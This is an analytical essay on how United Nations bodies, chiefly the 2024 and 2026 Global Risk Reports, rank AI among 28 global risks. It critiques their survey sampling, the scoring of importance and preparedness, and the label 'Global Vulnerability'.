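# How the United Nations assesses AI as a global and systemic risk

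## How the United Nations defines and assesses global risk

The United Nations (UN) has assessed artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to the world several times since 2024. UN staff put AI on a list of 28 global risks and polled officials, business people, academics and civil society groups about all of them, once in 2024 and again for a report in 2026. A group of outside experts who advised the Secretary-General surveyed several hundred specialists about AI alone. The UN's disaster office studies how one failure sets off others, and it treats AI as part of that problem. The UN consists of many bodies with very unequal authority, so these assessments do not represent a single UN view.

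### Who speaks, and with what authority

Governments make decisions in the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, an agreement that heads of state and government adopted in September 2024, calls the Assembly the UN's "chief deliberative, policymaking and representative organ". Most Assembly resolutions do not legally bind states, but they record what governments have accepted, and the Assembly uses them to give the UN's staff tasks and funding.

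The Secretary-General, António Guterres since 2017, heads that staff. He can commission studies, bring experts together and put proposals to governments, but he cannot bind any state. Officials at this level produced the list of 28 global risks, and governments did not negotiate it. According to the first Global Risk Report (United Nations, 2024), more than 20 technical specialists from across the organisation reviewed the list and two committees of senior officials endorsed it.

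Expert bodies have still less formal power. Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served "in their personal capacity", according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members of such a body speak only for themselves, so they can recommend things that their own governments or employers would resist, but they cannot make anyone comply.

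The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also part of the UN's staff, has a narrower job. It helps governments carry out the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing losses from disasters, and publishes research on how disasters come about. Its flagship publication, the Global Assessment Report, is separate from the Global Risk Report.

### The vocabulary, and one failure to try it on

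The UN has no official definition of a global risk. In the questionnaire for its first survey, the UN stated that it "does not define or endorse any single definition" and then offered one for the survey. In the 2024 report, a global risk is an event or condition that would significantly harm a large portion of humanity and the planet. The *UN Global Risk Report* website has "ecosystems" instead of "the planet", and the questionnaire has an "uncertain" event. No version puts a number on "significant" or "large", so the definition is more a rough guide for respondents than a test. The UN reports that it chose each of the 28 risks because the risk would harm both people and ecosystems, though some, such as a widespread debt crisis, fit that criterion only loosely.

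The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, adds to the confusion with its better-known Global Risks Report (with an "s"), also based on a survey. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers 33 risks and counts a risk as global if it would hurt a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. This definition is broader than the UN's because a purely economic loss would qualify. The Forum polled over 1,300 experts and the UN's second survey had 1,300 respondents, so a figure quoted without its source could easily come from either.

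An example makes the other terms easier to understand. Suppose one company runs the cloud servers and AI models that thousands of banks, hospitals and electricity-grid operators rely on, and it releases a faulty update.

Disaster specialists divide the danger into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is whatever may do harm, here the faulty update. Exposure is who or what the hazard could affect, here the institutions whose systems run on those servers and everyone they serve. Vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. A hospital with a local copy of its drug records and staff who remember the paper forms will struggle for a night, but one with neither may have to turn ambulances away. The division is useful because each part has a different remedy. The company can reduce the hazard by testing its updates better, customers can reduce their exposure by using several providers,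 and a hospital can reduce its vulnerability by rehearsing working offline.

The failure then spreads to other services. Card payments stop, so pharmacies and fuel stations cannot sell. Grid operators lose the software that forecasts demand and cut supply to some districts as a precaution. The power cuts affect hospitals that never bought anything from the company. They also affect some of the company's own data centres, which slows the repair. This is a cascade, a chain in which one risk, once it has happened, causes or worsens others.

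Systemic risk arises from the links between the parts of a system, through which one failure can spread and impair the whole. Each bank in the example may have picked the provider for sound reasons, perhaps because it was the most reliable on the market. An inspector who examined the banks one at a time could pass all of them and miss the danger, which lies in their shared dependence on that provider. UNDRR has made this idea central to its work on disasters.

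The outage would fall well short of the UN's definition of a global risk if it lasted one night in one country, but would probably meet it if it lasted several weeks across several continents. Even then, it would be hard to place on the UN's list of risks. The UN defines a breakdown in cybersecurity as a widespread failure to protect digital systems from unauthorised access, attack and malicious use, and a botched update involves none of these. "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" fits if AI models caused the damage, and "Technology-driven power concentration" fits the dependence on one firm. Two respondents could easily score the same outage under different headings, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between the scores for technological risks.

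The United Nations survey also simplifies cascades. Respondents each received five randomly assigned risks and named, for each, the one other risk most likely to cause it, the one most likely to worsen it and the one most likely to follow from it. These single steps can be joined into a map of the risks people associate with each other, but respondents were not asked whether a whole chain, such as one from an update to payments, power and hospitals, would run to its end.

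An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The outage falls far short of this because, even if it cost many lives, people could still repair the servers and change the contracts afterwards. Unlike other global risks, an existential risk allows no recovery, so an argument that AI poses one must also show why recovery would be impossible, for example because humans had permanently lost control over powerful systems.

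### Perceptions, findings and decisions

The United Nations produces at least three kinds of documents about risk, and each can be used to establish different things. A perception survey records what a particular group of people believed at a particular time. For its 2024 survey, the UN used academic and professional networks to find people with professional experience of risk, and told them they did not need specialised knowledge of any single risk. Their answers are good evidence of how such people see the world, but not an estimate of the probability of an AI disaster or a measure of public opinion. The UN can track changes in opinion by repeating the survey, as long as the new respondents resemble the first group.

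The United Nations argues in the 2024 report that technical assessments matter but that perceptions set priorities and decide which policies win support. This is a reasonable case for surveying perceptions, because work on a risk that ministers and executives do not worry about will be hard to fund, whatever the risk's true size. But Guterres's prefaces present respondents' opinions as fact. In the 2024 preface he wrote that "we remain dangerously unprepared for the risks that matter most". He may well be right, but the report rests on ratings of how well institutions could cope, so it can only show that respondents think so. In the preface to the second report, as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), he called its contents "the evidence that must inform our choices", though they are evidence only of what respondents believe.

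In a scientific assessment, specialists review published research by a stated method and report what the evidence supports, how confident they are and where they disagree. The model within the UN system is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Guterres has cited as the kind of expert body that keeps international cooperation tied to evidence. Findings can correct a common belief or show that the answer is unknown, but they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable or who should pay to reduce it. AI is hard to assess this way because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies, and the systems may change between the research and the review.

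Before the survey for the 2024 Global Risk Report, the Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver assessed a longlist of more than 100 risks. Its researchers reviewed the literature on each risk, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and analysed its potential impact. Those estimates helped the UN choose which risks to ask about, but the scores in the published ranking come from the survey respondents.

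A negotiated text shows what governments were willing to accept together. In the Pact for the Future, they wrote of global challenges, "some of which could overwhelm and threaten all of humanity". Enough delegations had to accept that sentence for it to be included, but nobody had to measure the risk. Silence in such a text is weak evidence that a risk is small, since some states may have objected to naming it. Unlike the other two kinds of source, a negotiated text has the power to give instructions. It can set up a body, assign a task or promise a review. Experts' findings may shape those instructions, but a resemblance between a report and a later resolution does not prove that they did.

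### What "Our Common Agenda" proposed

The Global Risk Report goes back to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 UN report by Guterres. He wrote it in response to a declaration on cooperation that governments had made in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to mark the UN's 75th anniversary. In a short passage on major risks, he argued that extreme, catastrophic and even existential risks now exist on several connected fronts. He wanted a better effort to define and identify them, but he did not want governments to wait for agreed definitions before acting, because preparation costs little compared with failure.

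His first proposal was a "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report", which the UN would present to member states every five years. It would draw on a network of leading thinkers and data inside and outside the organisation, with support from a new Futures Lab and existing work such as the International Monetary Fund's annual early warning exercise. Its purpose was to make sense of short-, medium- and long-term risks and, where appropriate, to link each one to arrangements for governing it and to the action it required.

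The UN's reports are more frequent than the 2021 proposal envisaged and draw on narrower evidence. The first survey ran from February to May 2024, and the second report came out on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua. Both reports rest on perception surveys, although the 2021 proposal did not mention an opinion poll. The second survey covered 1,300 people in 155 countries, according to the UN's page for the 2026 report. The first report kept the foresight part of the proposal in the form of four imagined futures, one of them built around a worldwide cybersecurity breakdown. The UN described these futures as "not predictions".

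AI hardly appears in the 2021 passage on risk. Guterres listed a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack, a nuclear event, an environmental disaster, and technological or scientific developments "gone awry". He named AI a few pages earlier, under digital policy, where he suggested that a future Global Digital Compact could promote its regulation. The UN therefore had separate lines of work on global risks in general and on the governance of digital technology from the beginning, and AI fell under both.

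The second proposal in the passage on risk was an Emergency Platform for complex global crises. The platform would start automatically when a crisis of any type grew large enough, and would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies, civil society and experts. It would not be a permanent institution. According to Guterres, member states liked the general idea but asked what would activate the platform, who would pay for it and how it would avoid duplicating existing bodies.

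Guterres responded with a policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, March 2023). It defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects across several sectors. Guterres identified two so far this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis. His list of possible future shocks included large-scale disruptive activity in cyberspace and disruptions to global digital connectivity, but it didn't name AI. A large enough version of the cloud outage would meet the definition, but slower harms from AI, such as growing bias or a gradual concentration of power, would not, because they are conditions rather than events. The UN's definition of global risk covers both, so even a working platform would have dealt with only some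 of the risks in the reports.

The brief presents the platform as a set of protocols and asks the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it. That request was the main point of dispute as governments negotiated the Pact for the Future, and criticism of the idea led to revisions. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, correctly predicted that questions about the platform's trigger, authority and resources would remain after the summit. The Pact drops the word "automatically" and, in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, commits to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States".

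By mid-2025, UN officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper on existing mechanisms and definitions. Consultations with governments were to follow in the last quarter of the year. In the first Global Risk Report, Guterres also promised standard operating procedures for such shocks by December 2025. These procedures can speed up his staff's work, but only governments could grant him the standing authority he had asked for.

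## The 2024 UN Global Risk Report

The UN planned to publish the first Global Risk Report before the Summit of the Future in September 2024, but it came out in July 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UN had collected the answers about AI by May 2024, so they were more than a year old when the report appeared. Respondents ranked "AI and frontier technologies" 17th out of 28 risks by importance, but the UN included it among 11 risks it considers both very important and poorly prepared for. How a risk ranked 17th could be in that group depends on how the UN calculated its scores.

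### Choosing the risks and the respondents

The Pardee Center assessed a longlist of more than 100 risks drawn from over 40 risk reports by governments, companies and civil society groups. UN staff kept only risks with a non-negligible probability and settled on 28 in consultations between December 2023 and February 2024. Four of the 28 count as technological: a breakdown in cybersecurity, geoengineering disasters, technology-driven power concentration, and negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies. Mis- and disinformation counts as political, though AI tools now produce a good deal of it.

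The Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk in Singapore led the design of the survey and analysed the answers, according to the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025). The UN sent personal links to the online questionnaire, which took about 25 minutes, and targeted five groups: officials of member states, non-profit organisations accredited to the UN, companies in the UN Global Compact (a UN scheme for responsible business), risk experts and academics, and the UN's own employees. Most respondents therefore either had a formal tie to the UN or worked on risk professionally.

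The UN received 1,786 responses and discarded 675. Of those, 511 came from people who had completed less than 53% of the questions, 144 from people who had not consented to take part, and 14 from people whom the analysts could not assign to a group. The other six came from member states that had already responded. That left 1,111 responses from 136 countries. The UN did not publish how many people it had invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate or tell whether those who ignored the invitation worried less about global risks than those who accepted it.

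Risk experts and academics made up the largest group, with 436 people, followed by 387 from civil society, 106 from business, 86 from the UN and 83 from member states. Thirteen fitted no group. *Further information on the UN Global Risk Report* (2024), on the UN's website, calls all 1,028 respondents who did not represent a member state "risk professionals", a loose description of those from civil society. Each member state could give one answer, and 110 of the 193 gave none that the UN could use. A government's answer had the same weight in the overall score as one academic's.

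The regional balance matters more for AI. Europe and Northern America supplied 514 respondents (46.3%), Sub-Saharan Africa 219, Latin America and the Caribbean 111, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia 90, Central and Southern Asia 79, Northern Africa and Western Asia 71, and Oceania 27. The United Nations calls this a fair geographical distribution, but the two Asian regions that contain China, India and Indonesia have more than half of the world's people and provided 15% of the answers. The published method mentions no weighting to correct for this.

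### From ratings to scores

Every respondent rated the likelihood that each of the 28 risks would harm a large portion of humanity by 2050. The scale ran from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), with 4 meaning neither likely nor unlikely. A second scale from 1 to 7 measured severity, or how bad the effects would be if the risk occurred by 2050.

The importance score is the likelihood rating multiplied by the severity rating, each at most 7, so the maximum is 49. The printed report calls the score only a "compound measure", but the United Nations' interactive *Risk Explorer* (2024) confirms that the ratings are multiplied. AI's score of 31.0 is what a risk would get if respondents rated it about 5.6 for both likelihood and severity. Climate change inaction, ranked first with 37.2, corresponds to about 6.1 on both scales, and a space-based event, ranked last with 23.4, to about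 4.8. By this conversion, all 28 risks lie within roughly a point and a quarter of each other on the original scales, and all are above the midpoint.

The scoring method also makes existential risk nearly invisible. It multiplies likelihood by severity, so a catastrophe that a respondent rated very unlikely (2) but extremely severe (7) would score 14, well below the lowest-ranked risk. The severity scale also stops at "extremely severe", so a disaster from which the world recovers in a decade and one from which it never recovers can both receive a 7.

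The rest of the questionnaire, including the questions about links between risks, covered only the five risks randomly assigned to each person. Respondents rated multilateral institutions' ability to identify each of these risks before it became a serious threat, to reduce its likelihood, and to mitigate its effects and ensure recovery. The preparedness score is the average of these three ratings. Because each of the 1,111 respondents rated only five of the 28 risks, a given risk had about 200 raters at most. AI's preparedness score therefore rests on far fewer answers than its importance score, which is based on up to 1,111.

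One question asked respondents to choose and rank the five risks that multilateral institutions should treat as their highest priorities up to 2050. Analysts gave five points for a first place, down to one point for a fifth. The UN described this method in an annex but did not print the resulting ranking. The ranking would have been useful for understanding views on AI, because someone can consider a risk only moderately important today and still want international institutions to start work on it first.

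### What respondents thought about AI

The table sets AI beside the risks closest to it in subject or in score.

| Risk | Importance rank | Importance score | Preparedness score | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Mis- and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14 | 31.7 | 3.9 | Yes |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
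| Proliferation of non-State actors | 18 | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Average of all 28 risks | – | 31.5 | 4.3 | – |

The UN uses the term "Global Vulnerability" for a risk that is seen as important and poorly prepared for. AI has this label, but its perceived importance is slightly below average, so the label is due more to a perceived lack of preparation.

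Respondents gave multilateral institutions 4.2 for identifying AI risks, 4.0 for reducing them and 4.1 for mitigating them. The averages for all 28 risks were 4.7, 4.1 and 4.1. Respondents thus thought institutions were about as able to reduce and mitigate AI risks as other risks, but noticeably worse at identifying them. The half-point gap in identification is large enough to take seriously even with only 200 raters. Better monitoring and scientific advice could address this specific complaint.

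A score of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7 is middling, and preparedness scores for individual risks ranged from 3.6 to 4.8. The scores support a milder description than the one given by the survey's designers in Singapore, who called preparedness for the Global Vulnerabilities "gravely lacking". Respondents also had no fixed standard, since the questionnaire labelled only the two ends of the scale, "not at all able" and "very able".

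The UN asked respondents when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity. Of those with an opinion, 42% chose the next one to seven years for AI, the highest share for any risk, ahead of 41% for a new pandemic and 38% for a cybersecurity breakdown. On this basis the UN named AI as the risk "most likely to occur" between 2025 and 2031, and IISD repeated the description. But the question was about timing rather than likelihood, and respondents could pick only one period for each risk. Mis- and disinformation, which 84% considered to be happening already, therefore could not have led the list for 2025 to 2031. The 42% is the share of respondents with an opinion who chose that period for AI, not the probability they gave it. AI's lead of one percentage point over a pandemic could also easily be due to chance.

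AI ranked in the regional top ten only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in Northern Africa and Western Asia. Cybersecurity breakdown ranked in the top ten in Northern Africa and Western Asia and in Central and Southern Asia. Neither risk made the top ten in Europe and Northern America, where many of the largest AI companies are based. The two regions with AI in their top ten supplied 161 respondents, about one in seven, so a survey with more people from Asia might have ranked AI higher overall. But those regional samples had only 71 and 90 people, so a risk could enter or leave a top ten by chance.

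AI is peripheral in the report's map of how global risks connect. Geopolitical tensions have the most links to other risks, and the report also describes mass movement of people, climate change inaction and social cohesion collapse as highly connected. A separate list shows the ten risks with the strongest connections and the consequences of each. Cybersecurity breakdown and mis- and disinformation are among the ten, but AI is not, and it appears only once among the consequences.

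The survey may understate AI's effect on other risks. Respondents could give only one answer to each question about links, so if AI contributes slightly to a dozen other risks but is the main cause of none, they would not choose it for any of them. Respondents also tended to link risks within the same category, and the technological category has only four risks.

Little is known about what respondents thought should be done about AI. Across all 28 risks, they most often chose joint action by several governments as the best response, and weak governance or coordination as the main barrier, with 1,568 mentions. But the United Nations reported barriers for individual risks only for the ten most important ones, and AI was not among them.

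### Two checks on the ranking

AI's rank depends on small differences in score. The nine risks ranked 12th to 20th, which include AI, lie within 1.7 points of each other on a scale that goes up to 49, from a new pandemic at 32.1 to social cohesion collapse at 30.4. If respondents had rated AI 0.1 points higher for both likelihood and severity, it would have tied with a new pandemic. Ratings about 0.05 points lower for both would have put it in 20th place.

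The UN published no margins of error. If individual scores for a risk had a standard deviation of 10 points, a plausible guess on a scale from 1 to 49, the average of 1,111 scores would have a margin of about 0.6 points either way. That is enough to put AI anywhere from 15th to 20th, even if every other score stayed the same. For a region with 71 respondents, the margin would be more than 2 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation assumes a random sample and the survey did not use one. It is safe to conclude that respondents considered AI less important than climate change inaction and more important than a space-based event. It is unclear whether they considered it less important than weapons of mass destruction, which ranked one place higher with 31.1.

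The second check concerns the list of Global Vulnerabilities, which the UN shows as a shaded area on a chart of importance and preparedness. The UN does not publish the boundary of that area, and no simple boundary fits the list. The proliferation of non-State actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups, ranks one place above technology-driven power concentration on importance and has a worse preparedness score (3.9 against 4.1). Any rule that selects risks for high importance and low preparedness would therefore include non-State actors if it included power concentration, but of the two, only power concentration is on the list.

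Multiplying each risk's importance score by 8 minus its preparedness score, so that poor preparation counts for more, nearly reproduces the UN's list of 11 Global Vulnerabilities. All 11 rank in the top 13, along with two risks that are not on the list, non-State actors in fourth place and large-scale war in 11th. Mis- and disinformation comes first with 141.6, which matches the UN's emphasis on it, and cybersecurity breakdown comes second with 130.0. AI comes tenth with 120.9, less than two points ahead of climate change inaction, which ranks 14th and which the UN left off the list.

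The most likely explanation is editorial. Apart from mis- and disinformation, the UN presents the Global Vulnerabilities as three clusters, each from a single category of risk. Non-State actors count as a societal risk, but their scores place them next to the technological risks, so including them would have broken the pattern. The list also seems to have varied slightly, since a later chapter omits large-scale pollution from the environmental cluster, which leaves ten risks instead of 11. The preparedness scores probably contain a misprint too, as the three ratings for mis- and disinformation average 3.8, not the published 4.0. None of this suggests that the UN manipulated the result. But "Global Vulnerability" is a judgement informed by the scores, and AI is a borderline enough case that another sensible team could have left it out.

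### What the AI label covers

The UN defined the AI risk as the adverse effects, intended or not, that progress in AI and related technological capabilities has on societies and ecosystems. It gave growing inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation as examples.

The examples do not include loss of human control over AI systems or the use of AI to design weapons. The wording allows for both, but respondents would have had to think of them unprompted. Neither risk was obscure by early 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN's examples describe harms that were already visible in 2024, which may have influenced how severe respondents judged the risk to be.

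Many respondents may not have seen the definition. The United Nations questionnaire showed it only when someone hovered over or tapped the name of a risk. Anyone who did neither rated the label alone, "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies". Other labels on the list begin with words such as "breakdown" or "collapse", which imply severe harm, but "negative outcomes" could describe harm of almost any severity. One respondent might have been thinking of a biased recruitment tool and another of a machine that nobody could switch off.

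The label also merges AI with other technologies, so the results cannot separate worry about AI from worry about quantum computers, for example. Worries about AI also fit under other headings, as the cloud outage did. Fake videos of politicians fit under mis- and disinformation, which came third, and automated hacking fits under cybersecurity. If people mostly used those other headings, 17th place understates how much AI worried them. If they counted the same fear under both, the score for AI is about right, but readers can learn little from it about AI in particular.

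This overlap also makes the network harder to interpret. The UN's definition of the AI risk includes inequality and misinformation as examples, but both are also separate risks on the list. Respondents who were asked what would follow from the AI risk could therefore choose two answers that the definition already counted as part of it.

### The four futures and the three promises

The UN Futures Lab, a foresight unit, based the report's four imagined futures on the ten most interconnected risks in the survey. The futures run to 2050, and each pairs a level of international cooperation with one dangerous event. To write them, the lab combined several standard scenario techniques with a computer model from the University of Denver, then showed the drafts to experts.

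In the worst scenario, called Breakdown, governments abandon their climate commitments, ice shelves collapse, and floods and famine drive people from their homes. In Status Quo, a convincing video campaign shows a country preparing for war against an ally. In Progress, governments coordinate well against a new pandemic. In Breakthrough, a sudden worldwide cybersecurity failure cuts off billions of people, and governments and companies fix it together within hours.

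None of these events starts with an AI failure. In *From Insights into Futures* (2024), the UN's online version, AI is mostly a tool or a reward. In Breakdown, countries that combine AI with satellite data protect themselves from the floods and gain an advantage over those that cannot. In Progress, cooperation against the pandemic prepares the ground for better governance of frontier technologies, although regulation still lags behind. In Breakthrough, AI is safely integrated across sectors and regions, and everyone shares the benefits. The fake video in Status Quo comes closest to an AI disaster, but the text does not mention AI there.

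How the UN built the scenarios partly explains this. It wanted one event from each cluster, and among the technological risks cybersecurity breakdown had the higher importance score, the lower preparedness score and the stronger connections. But this disaster, the only technological one, occurs in the scenario with the best cooperation, where it is over within hours. No scenario shows a technology failing while governments barely cooperate, which is the combination a reader concerned about AI would most want to see. Because the event and the level of cooperation change together, the four scenarios also cannot show how much of the difference between them is due to cooperation, although the UN's lesson is that cooperation makes the difference.

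The report ends with three commitments by the Secretary-General. He promised to immediately set up a task team on threats to the information ecosystem, focusing on how mis- and disinformation, the most prominent vulnerability, affect the UN's own work. He also committed to the set of procedures for complex global shocks and to a new Global Risk Report by December 2026. The survey's results on AI led to no specific commitment on AI governance, though the UN was already dealing with AI through its work on digital policy.

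### Why ask people what they fear?

Such rankings have a mixed record, and infectious disease is the clearest case. StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* quotes Børge Brende, president of the World Economic Forum, admitting that the threat had slipped down the Forum's rankings in the years before the pandemic. Heires (2021), in *World Economic Forum Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many*, reports that infectious disease ranked first by impact in January 2021. By 2024 it had dropped to 23rd on the two-year outlook, from sixth two years earlier. Iannuzzi Zubler (2024), of the insurer Zurich, writes in *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience* that the underlying risk of an epidemic stayed roughly flat while perceptions of it rose and fell.

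Psychologists call the usual cause the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. For instance, *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* reports that worry about floods is often much higher after a recent flood. News coverage has a similar effect. In a study by Combs and Slovic, which *Medicine in the Popular Press* describes, people's estimates of how often various causes kill tracked the space that newspapers gave to each cause and bore no relation to mortality statistics. Recent experience can also distort experts' judgement, according to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*.

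News coverage may explain some of the UN's results, but not all of them. Mis- and disinformation came third in a survey taken during a year full of national elections, when fake content was much in the news. But *Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk* (Wynes, Garard and colleagues, 2022) found that environmental risks stayed prominent in surveys of both scientists and business leaders even while COVID-19 dominated the news. The World Economic Forum also placed AI only 29th on its two-year outlook in 2024 and 31st in 2025, although companies were widely introducing AI tools and technology reporting focused on AI. The UN's respondents, who were looking ahead to 2050, put AI in the middle of their list. The longer horizon may account for part of the difference, though the two surveys also listed different risks and asked different people.

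The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the timing. *Too Big to Ignore* (Garschagen, Wood and colleagues, 2020) compared the Forum's survey, in which business leaders were the largest group, with a survey of more than 220 scientists who rated the same 30 risks. Both surveys put environmental risks at the top, but the scientists considered most risks more likely. Future Earth's *Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), a later round of the scientists' survey, concludes that such results depend on who is asked and when. Members of the public also worry about road safety and mental health, neither of which is on the UN's list of 28 risks. Both were prominent in the World Risk Poll, which conducted over 147,000 interviews in 142 countries, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape*.

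Respondents' knowledge of AI may affect how they rank it as a risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowing less about the research may make people less worried, or people who already worry about catastrophe may be more likely to read it. The UN asked respondents about their fields of expertise, including information and communications technology, but published no results by field, so it is impossible to tell whether those who knew most about AI ranked it higher.

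An alternative is to ask only specialists, and to ask them for numbers. This is a form of expert elicitation, which Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines as seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity in the expert's own field, often as probabilities. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that it is not an easy substitute for doing the science. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* adds that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. The experts were much too confident, though laypeople did even worse.

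*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) gives an idea of what the UN could have asked. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and 214 completed all three. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They could therefore express a small chance of disaster, which a single score out of seven does not allow. The levels had explicit thresholds, with catastrophic financial loss starting at $100 billion. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because existing estimates of the damage from AI already exceeded it. The response rate is known for two of the recruitment channels, where 20% of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The results are still opinions, and the experts may be overconfident. But later events could prove their estimates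 wrong, which is not possible with a score of 31.0.

The UN's defence is that perceptions guide action, and Garschagen and colleagues support this premise. They cite research in which risk perception is a major influence on what people do to reduce a risk, and they argue that governments, scientists and companies reversed the damage to the ozone layer because they came to see it as a shared problem. They concede that nobody knows how much agreement is needed before collective action starts.

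This defence is strongest when the survey respondents are the people who make the decisions. In the UN's sample, 83 of the 1,111 respondents answered for governments, and the published report does not show how they ranked AI. It notes only that all groups agreed on the most pressing risks. Civil society groups and academics also influence policy, but usually by persuading officials, so the officials' ranking would have been a more useful guide to what governments might accept on AI.

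The UN did not always keep to its own defence either. Its online summary of the findings describes pandemics and space-based events as "overlooked" because they rarely reached a regional top ten. A risk can only be overlooked if it is larger than people believe, and the UN would have needed an estimate from outside the survey to show that. It had probability estimates from the Pardee Center but did not print them next to the respondents' scores.

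## The 2026 UN Global Risk Report

The second Global Risk Report came out on 15 September 2026. The UN again asked about 28 risks, and 1,300 people in 155 countries answered, up from 1,111 in 136 countries two years earlier. They came from governments, international organisations, civil society, companies and universities, much like the first group. The UN said that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the risk of power concentration, "rose sharply". How to interpret that rise depends on how close together the scores were in 2024 and whether the two groups of respondents were alike.

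### Where concern about AI grew

The UN's summary gives no figure for the rise. The 2024 scores were so close that a fairly small change of opinion could move a risk up several places. Two more points would have lifted AI from 17th to tenth if every other score had stayed the same, and respondents could have added them by rating its likelihood and severity just under 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scales. AI may also have risen in the ranking because other risks fell. Biorisks and new pandemics scored little more than a point above AI in 2024, and the UN reports that their perceived importance has since fallen more than that of any other risk.

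The summary also treats AI and power concentration together, although they are separate risks on the list and can call for opposite remedies. Someone who fears an accident with a powerful AI system might want only a few, closely supervised developers, while someone who fears the power of technology companies would probably want more competitors.

AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. This is probably the most reliable regional result, because the region had by far the most respondents in 2024 and larger samples vary less by chance. It also affects the overall ranking most if the second survey had a similar regional balance. But five of the region's top ten risks in 2024 were environmental, and environmental risks as a category have since lost a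 little importance, so AI may have risen partly because they fell.

In Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, AI was already among the top ten risks in 2024. Respondents there have become more worried about AI, the growing power of technology companies, and a possible global financial crisis. Pandemics and biorisks dropped out of the top ten in every region, which freed two places in this region's list.

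Neither survey used a random sample, so concern about AI could have risen only because the second group included more people who work on technology. But much stayed the same. Climate change inaction is still the most important risk, respondents still prefer joint action by governments to any other response, and the three main obstacles they named (weak governance, lack of political consensus, and lack of trust and accountability) were also the top three in 2024. A group with a very different outlook would probably have changed at least one of these results. I would therefore be surprised if the difference in respondents explained the entire rise in concern about AI, though the headline results don't rule it out.

 

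The 2026 UN Global Risk Report warns that the environmental risks that slipped down its list have become less visible but are no less dangerous. By the same reasoning, AI's rise up the list shows that it has become more visible. It takes scientific work, such as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, to assess whether AI has also become more dangerous.

### Preparedness for technological risks

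Respondents considered the multilateral system least prepared for technological risks, as they had in 2024. That year, the four technological risks had an average preparedness score of 4.05, compared with 4.25 for societal risks, the next lowest category. The table compares the 2024 ranks with those Xinhua reports for 2026. A rank of 28 means respondents thought institutions were least prepared for that risk.

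| Risk | Preparedness score, 2024 | Rank, 2024 | Rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.1 | 21 | 24 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 4.1 | 22 | 27 |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 4.1 | 23 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 3.9 | 27 | 26 |

AI's drop of three places is weak evidence of a loss of confidence. In 2024 AI tied with geoengineering and power concentration at 4.1, and the published ratings behind each score add up to 12.3. AI ranked 21st rather than 23rd only because of decimals the UN did not publish, so its real drop may have been a single place.

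Chance could also explain a larger move, since only about 200 people rated each risk in 2024. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reasonable guess for a seven-point scale, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. In 2024, AI's average rating differed by 0.2 points from those of large-scale war, six places above it, and cybersecurity breakdown, six places below.

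Ranks also don't show changes that affect the whole list. Guterres wrote in the foreword that respondents see the institutions expected to respond as "less able to act", which suggests that many preparedness scores fell. Cybersecurity breakdown rose one place, but its own score could still have fallen. Technological risks do worst as a group, but none of the four is in last place.

The 2026 results strengthen the case for calling AI a Global Vulnerability, a label it only just qualified for in 2024. If AI's importance has risen and preparedness for it has stayed about the same, the label now depends less on where the UN sets the threshold.

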